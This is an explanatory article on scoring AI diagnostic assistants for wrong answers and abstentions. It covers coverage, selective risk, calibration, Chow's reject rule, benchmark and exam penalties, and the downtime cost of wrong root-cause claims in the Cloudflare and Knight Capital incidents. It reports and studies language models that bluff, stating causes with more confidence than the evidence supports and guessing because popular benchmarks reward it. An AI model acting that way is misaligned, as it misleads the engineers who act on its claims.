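# Scoring wrong answers and abstentions in AI diagnostic assistants

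## What does it mean for a diagnostic assistant to bluff or to decline?

A diagnostic assistant is an AI system that advises people on the cause of a problem and leaves the action to them. The problem may be a website that no longer loads, a patient with an unexplained fever or an engine that lost power on take-off. Newer assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. These models can nearly always produce an explanation that reads well. When the evidence is thin, an assistant may bluff, which means naming a cause with more confidence than the evidence supports. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. The assistant may instead abstain, which means declining to name a cause, for example by replying that the evidence does not settle it.

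Bluffing is common outside diagnosis too. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. They compare the models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing. They attribute much of the problem to the marking scheme, which people can change.

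### One outage, from alert to repair

Cloudflare runs a network that passes requests from visitors to many websites and filters out hostile ones. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), an account by the company's chief executive, traces the failure to a change that engineers made to database access permissions at 11:05 UTC. Every few minutes, a query to that database builds a file for Bot Management, the component that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. After the change, the query began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than 200, the limit set in the software that routes traffic. That software crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

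The engineers on call knew none of this at first. They had metrics, which are measurements over time, such as the number of "5xx" codes that servers return when they fail. They had logs, the records that programs write as they run, including a line showing that part of the routing software had stopped on an error it could not handle. They also had a history of recent changes, which *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, recommends checking early because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it.

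An automated test caught the fault at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. The metrics were misleading because the permissions change was reaching the database machines gradually. Each new file came out good or bad by chance, so the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on outside machines, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected a DDoS attack, a deliberate flood of junk traffic. At 13:05 the responders reduced the damage by routing two services around the newest version of the failing software, although they had not yet found the fault. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic using an earlier copy. The last services recovered at 17:06.

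Repair and diagnosis therefore overlap, and repair often has priority. Google Cloud describes its own incidents in four stages: the alert, mitigation, the search for the root cause and a written review. The root cause is the fault that set off the incident, as distinct from its symptoms. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test set of cloud incidents, points out that engineers often state the root cause as "A due to B", such as error pages due to an oversized file. A claim can get A right and B wrong. In one of the benchmark's cases, a model correctly named file upload as the part that had failed, but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. Automatic scoring by shared words still gave the answer high marks.

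A diagnostic assistant gives its advice after an alert fires and before an engineer decides what to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that opens an investigation from an alarm or a ticket, posts its hypotheses and findings where the team works, and proposes a specific operation and the steps to undo it. The operation runs only if a person approves it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, an AI coding service. The agent put a diagnosis on the ticket in under 14 minutes, and the engineer then had to evaluate it and decide what to do.

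The hard part of such a diagnosis is telling the cause from other problems that occur alongside it. In an AWS worked example, a shop's checkout and its payment gateway both slow down. The gateway's slowdown began after the checkout's, so it was a symptom, even though it looked like the cause. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at separating causation from correlation.

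Medicine poses a similar problem, and engineers have borrowed its vocabulary. Google's method includes steps called "triage", "diagnose", "test and treat" and "cure". Doctors also reason from symptoms to a hidden cause, order tests to distinguish between possible causes, and may have to stabilise the patient before they know what is wrong. The main difference is that engineers can often restore yesterday's file and see whether the errors stop, or reproduce the fault on a spare copy of the system, while doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state or experiment on a copy. Wrong guesses should therefore do less harm in engineering, though they still do some. Even so, Google concedes that engineers often find only probable causes, because several factors may act together and reproducing a failure may mean more downtime.

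### Four replies to the same question

Prince's account mentions no AI assistant. Suppose, however, that at noon the responders had asked one what was causing the errors. Here are four replies it might have given, all of them invented:

- A right cause: "The 11:05 permissions change put duplicate rows into the Bot Management file. The file now exceeds the routing software's limit and crashes it. Restore the previous version."
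- A wrong cause, stated confidently: "A large DDoS attack is overloading the network. Tighten the traffic filters."
- A hedged hypothesis: "The Bot Management file may be at fault, since the errors come and go in step with its five-minute refresh. I have not ruled out an attack."
- An abstention that names the missing evidence: "The evidence so far does not settle the cause. An attack and a bad internal file would both fit. The crash log from one failing server, and the file's size before and after 11:05, would tell them apart."

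The DDoS reply is a bluff, and the right one may be too. If the assistant had guessed a likely cause without looking at the file or the crash log, it would have been correct by luck, and the responders could not have told that it was guessing. Models are much better at giving true answers than at claiming only what the evidence establishes. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models case files from accident, vehicle-defect and server investigations. One leading commercial model identified the right cause in 84% of the cases, but in 91% of its answers it presented as established what the evidence only suggested, a fault known as overstatement. The 91% comes from another language model acting as judge, and a second judge put it at 55%. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but the rate is high by either count.

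One of their cases shows what a good abstention looks like. A small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees, and the official investigation found a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. A test after the accident had found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were missing. A small untrained model gave a serious engine defect as the cause and closed the case. After training on example investigations, the same model left the case open and listed both gaps. An investigator can act on that reply, which makes it much more useful than an equally honest "I don't know".

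### Counting answers and errors

Evaluators need numbers over many cases to compare assistants. The table lists ten invented outages and, for each, the cause an assistant named, the confidence it stated and the cause engineers later found.

| Case | Cause named by the assistant | Stated confidence | Cause found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expired certificate | 99% | Expired certificate |
| 2 | Full disk | 99% | Full disk |
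| 3 | Faulty software release | 95% | Faulty software release |
| 4 | DDoS attack | 95% | Oversized configuration file |
| 5 | Wrong network route | 90% | Wrong network route |
| 6 | Memory leak | 90% | Memory leak |
| 7 | Failed power supply | 90% | Failed power supply |
| 8 | Slow database | 70% | Faulty software release |
| 9 | None (abstained) | – | Memory leak |
| 10 | None (abstained) | – | Never established |

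Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With *C* correct answers and *E* errors in *N* cases, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write them as

coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*  and  selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*).

The assistant in the table answered eight times out of ten and was wrong twice, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. Neither figure means much without the other. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of answers, which is zero.

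Reducing risk usually reduces coverage too. If the assistant had abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%, it would not have answered case 8, leaving a coverage of 70% and a risk of one in seven, about 14%. But abstaining more often reduces risk only if the confidence is informative. With a threshold of 95%, only four answers would remain, including the false DDoS alarm, so the risk would return to 25% at half the original coverage. A better method of selecting answers can improve both figures at once. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a language model's answers to trivia questions to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

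Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. If every outage had two equally common possible causes, an attack and an internal fault, an assistant that picked one by coin toss and always stated 50% confidence would be right about half the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help responders identify the cause. It would lack resolution, the ability to give higher confidence to answers that turn out right than to those that turn out wrong.

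The opposite failing is easier to overlook because the system is good. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 90 out of 100 outages correctly but states 99% confidence each time. A team that believes the figure expects one error and gets ten, with nothing to distinguish the wrong answers from the rest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. For the assistant in the table, mean confidence over the eight answers is 91% and accuracy is 75%, so its overconfidence is 16 points. When the same study varied the difficulty of one task, the models' overconfidence grew as the task became harder. This is a problem for diagnosis because teams seldom need an assistant for easy outages.

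Coverage, risk and calibration describe an assistant's behaviour. To judge how good that behaviour is, an evaluation also needs a value function, which assigns a number to each right answer, wrong answer or abstention. (The term has a different meaning in reinforcement learning.) Binary scoring, the most common rule, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, the assistant in the table scores 6 points, and a blind guess in case 9 could have raised its score but not lowered it. If each error instead loses a point, the total falls to 4 and the same guess could raise or lower the score. How confident a system should be before it answers depends on the size of that penalty.

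### How a language model comes by its habits

A value function can also shape a model during training, which begins with pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. This procedure rewards likely continuations without separately checking whether they are true. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors follow even from flawless text. For example, an obscure person's birthday fits no pattern, so a model whose training text lacked the date may well fill in a plausible one.

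The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to predict those replies word by word, as before, picking up their manner as well as their content. Bi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 545 example investigations, which a larger model had written from the case files and their known outcomes.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A program or a judge gives each answer a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely in future. The value function therefore shapes the model's answers as well as measuring them. Bi and colleagues gave +1 when the model's decision to close a case or leave it open matched the recorded label and −1 when it did not, with small deductions for formatting errors.

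Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models tuned to follow instructions are less well calibrated than their pretrained originals. They also found that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer of their own than in the identical answer from a user.

There is little dispute about how to rank the replies. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's published ranking, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. How far apart their scores should be is less settled. A scale with three outcomes also has no obvious place for a hedged hypothesis, and no way to score an abstention that points to the crash log above one that offers nothing. At noon on 18 November, for example, when the network was failing and recovering every few minutes, it is unclear how many right answers would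 have made up for one false report of an attack, or how much credit "check the file's size" would have deserved.

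## How large must the penalty for a wrong answer be before guessing stops paying?

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The Greek letter lambda stands for the error penalty. Suppose also that an assistant's best explanation of an outage has probability *p* of being right. If the assistant gives that explanation, it gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *p*. Its average score for answering is therefore

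*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

An abstention scores 0 whatever the cause turns out to be, so answering pays only if this quantity is above 0, which means that *p* > λ(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + λ) > λ, and dividing by 1 + λ gives

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, *t*. To get the highest average score, an assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstain when it is below. At exactly *t*, both choices give the same average score. The table applies this rule to an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

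| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold *t* | Average score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The penalty needed to discourage a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores worse on average than abstaining once the penalty λ exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). That threshold is 1 for a coin toss between two causes and 9 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right. The required penalty rises steeply near certainty, reaching 99 for a confidence threshold of 99%.

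The invented assistant gave six right answers and two wrong ones on ten outages and abstained on the other two, so it scores 6 − 2λ. At λ = 3 that is 0, the same as if it had never answered. If it had answered only when its stated confidence was at least 75%, it would have withheld its wrong answer about the slow database and scored 3. At λ = 9 the same method leaves four answers, including the false DDoS alarm, for a total of 3 − 9 = −6. The rule is about the real chance of being right, so a system that misjudges this chance can follow the rule and still lose points.

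### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. Chow described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognition, where a program assigns an input to a class or rejects it as too doubtful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based treatment of abstention to this "pioneering work".

Researchers in that tradition usually count losses instead of points. A right answer loses nothing, a wrong one loses 1 and a rejection loses some amount *c* in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives one form of the rule for problems with many possible classes, such as the possible causes of an outage. The program finds the most probable class and rejects the input if that class's probability is no higher than 1 − *c*, so the threshold *t* is 1 − *c*. If a rejection loses a fifth as much as an error, *t* is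 0.8 and λ is 4. The most probable cause may still be improbable. If the likeliest of five explanations has a 40% chance of being right, an assistant should withhold it under any penalty λ above two thirds.

An assistant can follow the rule without an exact estimate of its chance of being right. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), where *c* is 0.2, the program answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. An error in the estimate changes what the assistant does only if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

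Chow also showed that the error rate of an ideal system follows from how often it withholds an answer. If such a system raises its threshold slightly above 75%, each additional answer it withholds had about a 75% chance of being right, so it gives up three right answers for every error it avoids. If it starts from 90%, it gives up nine. These numbers are the values of λ at the two thresholds. The penalty is therefore the number of right answers an evaluator would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

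### Credit for abstaining

An evaluator can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. A system with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by answering and *t* by abstaining, so it should answer when *p* is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version when they explain a scoring rule to a model, because the credit for abstaining is the threshold. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a system should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

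Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns the credit for abstaining into a penalty for errors. With *t* = 0.75, the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error change from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and to 1, 0 and −3 after the division. This is the rule with λ = 3. The conversion preserves the order of the averages, so both versions rank any set of assistants identically. The assistant with ten outages averages 0.7 when an abstention earns half a point. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.4, its average when an error loses one point.

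A system that always abstains scores differently under the two versions. With a penalty for wrong answers, it scores zero, so a system with a negative total would have done better to abstain on every case. With a credit for abstaining, it averages *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a reader who doesn't know this may think an average of 0.6 is respectable, even though abstaining on every case would have earned 0.75.

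The same reasoning applies when some abstentions are more useful than others. If a right answer scores *R*, a wrong one *W* and an abstention *A*, answering has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds (*A* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*). If λ is 1 and an abstention that tells the engineers to check the file's size scores 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 50% to 65%. The assistant should therefore be more confident before it names a cause when its abstention would be more useful.

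### What popular benchmarks reward

Binary scoring sets λ = 0, so the threshold is also 0. A guess then never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model with no information about someone's birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about ten points, and one that always abstains gets none. A penalty of only 0.003 would make these guesses score worse on average than abstaining, but it would barely discourage a guess with a 30% chance of being right.

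Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that, whatever a test-taker believes about a question, some guess has a strictly higher expected score than any abstention. Their proof assumes that at least one response from a finite list earns the point. The responses' chances of earning it must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero, while an abstention has none. The assumption matters for diagnosis because a benchmark may record "undetermined" as the right answer when investigators never found the cause. A system that declines to name a cause then earns the point even under binary scoring.

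Such benchmarks are rare among the influential ones. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each use their own. Of the ten different tests, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

WildBench may score an honest "I don't know" below an invented answer. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help to solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. SWE-bench, the test closest to an engineer's work, consists of 2,294 software problems from public projects. It gives the same score to a faulty repair and a statement that the model could not find a repair.

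Ten tests are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. HELM's wider collection includes some questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer, such as one where the reader could only guess a bomber's identity from religion. But developers pay most attention to the headline rankings, and they use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. If nine of the ten best-known tests set λ at 0, a separate test of honesty has little influence on those choices. Developers' own reports include exceptions, such as the "net score" that Kalai and colleagues cite from Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. This score adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, so λ is 1.

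### Two models on the same questions

OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model declined to answer about half of the questions, and the older one declined almost none. To show how much can depend on λ, the table gives the published percentages and the resulting score per 100 questions for three values of λ.

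| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always declining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Binary scoring puts o4-mini ahead by two points. With a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, the two models' scores are equal when 22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ, or 49λ = 2, which makes λ about 0.04. Any larger penalty reverses the order. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the other model, and 2 of those extra answers were right and 49 wrong. Preferring o4-mini therefore means valuing one right answer more than avoiding 24 wrong ones. An engineer in the middle of an outage certainly wouldn't accept that exchange, and few people who rely on a model for facts would.

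At λ = 1 both models score below zero, worse than a program that refused every question, because each got fewer than half of its answers right. The newer model was right in 22 out of 48 (46%) and the older in 24 out of 99 (24%). Each model's total falls to zero when the threshold equals its percentage, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.85 for the newer model and 0.32 for the older. A model that could tell its better answers from its worse ones would still have done better than refusing every question, because it would have given only the better ones and finished above zero.

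Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and got somewhat different percentages, but the conclusion is the same. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and wrong on 20.8%, and o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini now overtakes o4-mini at a λ of about 0.08, and at λ = 1 GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2.

Nobody told the models about a penalty in either comparison, so the negative scores show how they usually answer, not the best they could do under such a rule. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for the other model. Its accuracy had been lower in the ordinary test because it declined to guess, not because it had less knowledge. Both models are now old, and OpenAI reported in the same article that some models score near 100% on SimpleQA.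 The arithmetic will matter again on any test hard enough to make current models unsure of their answers.

### Penalties in human exams

Examiners have used the same arithmetic for decades. On the old SAT, the American college entrance test, multiple-choice questions had five options. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a quarter of a point and a blank earned 0. A student who guessed blindly had a 20% chance of being right and would score 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average. That chance equals the threshold for answering when λ = 0.25. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and would do better on average by answering.

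The College Board, which runs the SAT, announced in March 2014 that it would drop the deduction. The change took effect in 2016, as PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT* had reported it would. According to Education Week (2014), the aim was to remove "some of the strategy from test-taking". Inside Higher Ed described students playing "strategy games" about when they had eliminated enough options to make a guess worthwhile, which in effect meant comparing *p* with *t*.

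Other exams follow the same principle, setting the penalty at 1/(*n* − 1) for a question with *n* options. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch medical progress test in which the penalty ran from a quarter of a point for five options to a full point for two. With this penalty, blind guessing gains nothing on average, but leaving a question blank never raises the expected score of a candidate who judges the chances correctly, because the most likely of *n* options always has at least a one-in-*n* chance of being right.

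People still leave questions blank. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave volunteers 20 history questions from SAT subject practice tests. With no penalty for errors, everyone answered every question. With a quarter-point penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84. Baldiga later had everyone answer the same questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and found no difference between men and women in knowledge or confidence. Among equally knowledgeable people, those who skipped questions scored lower. According to the later journal version of the paper, differences in attitude to risk accounted for less than half of the gap between men and women.

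Results from larger exams are mostly similar. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied Chile's national college entrance exam before and after it dropped its penalty. The change reduced a large gap between men and women in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in results, mainly among the strongest candidates. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, studied an exam in which the questions that carried a penalty were chosen randomly for each student. Attitude to risk affected how students answered but not their overall scores, and women outperformed men by more on the questions with a penalty. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, used data from Turkey's university entrance exam and estimated that penalties make scores considerably more accurate while cautious candidates lose only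 a little. They argue for keeping the penalty on that basis.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, gave 337 Dutch trainee radiologists 200 true-or-false questions. In one half of the test, trainees lost a point for each error and could choose "don't know". In the other half, errors carried no penalty and they had to answer. Random guessing in the penalised half would neither gain nor lose points on average, yet the trainees chose "don't know" more than a quarter of the time. After allowing for background such as years of training, knowledge measured in the unpenalised half explained 27% of the variation in the penalised scores, and the tendency to choose "don't know" explained a further 8%.

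van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 Dutch medical students through a change from a penalised test to one in which they had to answer everything. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one. They had apparently known more than their scores showed. The effect was strongest in the first year and about half as large in the fifth. Within some groups of fifth-year students it was reversed, perhaps because they had learned to use the blank option to their advantage.

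Scores under these penalties therefore reflect willingness to take risks as well as knowledge, and the dispute is over how much this distorts the result. It is also unclear whether the penalties make scores more reliable. Ravesloot and colleagues found that the penalised half ranked trainees more consistently than the other half, with a reliability of 0.74 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite with 298 medical students, with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.77 with the penalty and 0.80 and 0.82 without it. The two studies used different statistical methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

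### What carries over to machines

The formula applies unchanged to a diagnostic assistant, because it contains only a probability and three scores. Much of the controversy over penalties in schools concerns unfairness to cautious students, who may leave blanks and lose a university place to someone who knows no more. That concern does not apply to a language model. An evaluator buying a diagnostic assistant also wants to know how readily it answers, since this determines how many wrong causes will reach the engineers. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues mention a similar argument about doctors, that knowledge is only useful if its owner is willing to use it. A score that mixes knowledge with readiness to answer may therefore be close to what the evaluator needs, although in an exam it is a flawed measure of knowledge. The mixing is also a problem when the aim is to find out which of two models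 knows more, as the rerun with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini showed.

The reliability of scores is also a smaller concern when testing models than when testing people. Human exams are short because people tire, and with only 100 questions a few lucky guesses can change the ranking. An evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions and repeat them.

For people, a penalty for wrong answers and a credit for abstaining are not quite interchangeable. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two lead to the same decisions only if the test-taker is risk-neutral, caring about the average score and not how much it may vary. With a penalty of λ = 3, a right answer scores four points more than a wrong one, while in the equivalent credit version it scores only one point more, so a nervous student may well react differently to the two. A model trained to maximise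 its average reward has a risk-neutral objective in theory, but experiments are needed to show whether it behaves that way when the scoring rule is stated in the question. A small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that performance was similar under both versions.

A system with poor estimates of its own chances may answer when it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose that an assistant is right in only 75% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. At λ = 3, these answers break even on average. At λ = 5, the threshold is 83%, so the assistant would still give them and would lose an average of half a point on each. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better than a single threshold in classifying remote-sensing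 images. An outage assistant that blames attacks too often could likewise have a stricter threshold for attacks than for full disks.

The size of the penalty is the part of exam scoring that applies least to diagnosing outages. Examiners deducted a quarter of a point on five-option questions to cancel out the gains from lucky guesses. An outage doesn't come with a list of options. If a hundred causes are possible, the examiners' formula gives a penalty of 1/99, or about 0.01 points. That would discourage only guesses with less than a 1% chance of being right, and a guess with a 30% chance would still gain about 0.29 points on average. The reason for a larger penalty is that someone may act on the answer, so its size has to depend on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does compared with the benefit of a right one.

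## What does a wrong root-cause claim cost during an outage, compared with no claim?

Minutes of downtime are a convenient unit for comparing a wrong claim with no claim. Suppose an assistant names a cause and is right with probability *p*. A right claim shortens the outage by *S* minutes. A wrong one wastes *W* minutes while engineers pursue it. With probability *h*, it also leads them to do something harmful, such as shutting down a healthy system, which adds another *H* minutes. If the assistant abstains, the engineers lose only the few seconds it takes to read the reply and then carry on as they would have without it, so an abstention counts as zero.

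A wrong claim therefore costs *W* + *hH* minutes on average, and the average gain from making a claim is

*pS* − (1 − *p*)(*W* + *hH*).

Dividing by *S* gives the penalised score *p* − λ(1 − *p*), with

λ = (*W* + *hH*)/*S*.

The error penalty, λ, is the average loss from a wrong claim divided by the average gain from a right one. As in Chow's rule, the assistant should answer when *p*, the probability that its claim is right, is above *t* = λ/(1 + λ). Losses and gains can also be measured in dollars or failed requests, which may be better units than minutes when some minutes of an outage do far more damage than others.

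### Claims with and without a cheap check

In the first example, engineers can test a claim only by working on it for a while. The invented figures are *S* = 30 minutes, *W* = 15 minutes, *h* = 0.1 and *H* = 300 minutes. A wrong claim then loses 15 + 0.1 × 300 = 45 minutes on average. This makes λ 45/30 = 1.5 and *t* 0.6, so an assistant that is 55% likely to be right should abstain.

Two thirds of that loss comes from an action that follows only one wrong claim in ten, so the result is sensitive to *H*, the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Doubling *W* raises the threshold from 60% to 67%, while setting *H* to 3,000 minutes (about two days) raises it to 91%.

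Now suppose that engineers can check the claim safely in two minutes, for example by looking up the size of a file. A wrong claim wastes two minutes and leads to no harmful action, so λ is 2/30, or about 0.07, and *t* is about 0.06. The assistant should name this cause even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of being right. (Engineers spend the two minutes on right claims too, but deducting them from *S* barely changes the result.)

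The table adds two intermediate cases. In one, engineers can reverse the harmful action, so they lose 10 minutes instead of 300. In the other, the two-minute check misses one wrong claim in ten, and engineers lose the full average of 45 minutes pursuing it.

| Kind of claim | Average loss if wrong (minutes) | λ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quick check, action hard to undo | 15 + 0.1 × 300 = 45 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
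| No quick check, action easy to undo | 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 16 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Quick check that misses one error in ten | 2 + 0.1 × 45 = 6.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quick, reliable check | 2 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The same assistant, with the same chance of being right, should face a penalty about twenty times larger in the first row than in the last, because the right penalty depends on how easily engineers can check a claim and undo any actions they took based on it.

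Some quick checks can mislead engineers or disturb the system. Google gives the example of engineers who suspect a broken connection between an application server and its database. They might ping the database from their own computer, sending it a small message and waiting for a reply. If a firewall accepts messages only from the application server, the ping will fail even though the connection works. Turning on more detailed logging may further slow a service that is already slow, and engineers then can't tell whether the original fault is getting worse. According to Prince, Cloudflare's debugging tools slowed the network's responses on 18 November 2025 because they used so much processing power adding detail to error records.

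Engineers may do best to check an unlikely cause first when the check is reliable and costs little. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) derives the order of checks with the lowest expected cost of repair. It assumes that exactly one component is faulty, that a test of any component settles whether it works, and that the cost of a test does not depend on earlier ones. Under these assumptions, engineers should start with the component that has the highest ratio of fault probability to checking cost.

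Suppose a database has a 60% chance of being at fault and takes 30 minutes to check, while a full disk has a 10% chance and takes two minutes. Dividing probability by checking time gives 2 percentage points per minute for the database and 5 for the disk, so engineers should check the disk first, even though the database is six times as likely to be the cause. The two checks then take 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 minutes on average, compared with 30 + 0.4 × 2 = 30.8 minutes if they start with the database. An assistant that names only its most probable cause would send them to the database first.

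Google recommends testing the most likely causes first, while considering the risks of each test. That gives the same order when all the tests take about the same time. Assuming a single fault is usually reasonable, because two components rarely fail together by chance. But that assumption would have misled the responders at Cloudflare, whose status page went down by coincidence during the outage.

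### What wrong diagnoses have cost

Prince's account allows a rough estimate of the time lost to the false report of an attack in the Cloudflare outage. The responders took 125 minutes, until 13:37, to become confident of the cause. They spent part of that time on the suspected attack, which members of the team feared was a continuation of recent large ones, and part on Workers KV, a storage service whose errors at first looked like the source of the trouble. They tried to restore the service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Prince does not say how many minutes the team lost to the suspected attack, so 125 is only an upper limit.

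A correct claim at noon could have saved up to 97 minutes, the time left until 13:37. If a false report of an attack had wasted 15 minutes and led to no harmful action, λ would have been about 0.15 and *t* about 0.13, and one correct claim would have made up for six false reports. If the false report had instead occupied the responders for the full 97 minutes, λ would have been 1 and *t* 0.5, so an assistant should still have made a claim if it was more likely to be right than wrong.

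The estimate would be higher if the responders had acted on the report by tightening their traffic filters. Part of Cloudflare's network was still on older routing software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would already have been blocking many real people, and stricter filters could have blocked more.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made a much more expensive mistake on 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes it in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server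 still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order accidentally activated it. A change in 2005 meant the old function could not recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse because those servers then began to run the old function as well. The SEC does not record the staff's reasoning, but the step makes most sense if they blamed the new code. That was a natural suspicion so soon after a change, and returning to an earlier version ended the main failure at Cloudflare. At Knight, however, the earlier version contained the fault. A rollback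 is a safe test of a diagnosis only if engineers know that the old version still works.

The SEC does not give the time of the removal or attribute any part of the loss to it, so *H* is unknown. Over the 45 minutes, the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, even a small chance of such a step would matter more than any time engineers might waste on a wrong lead.

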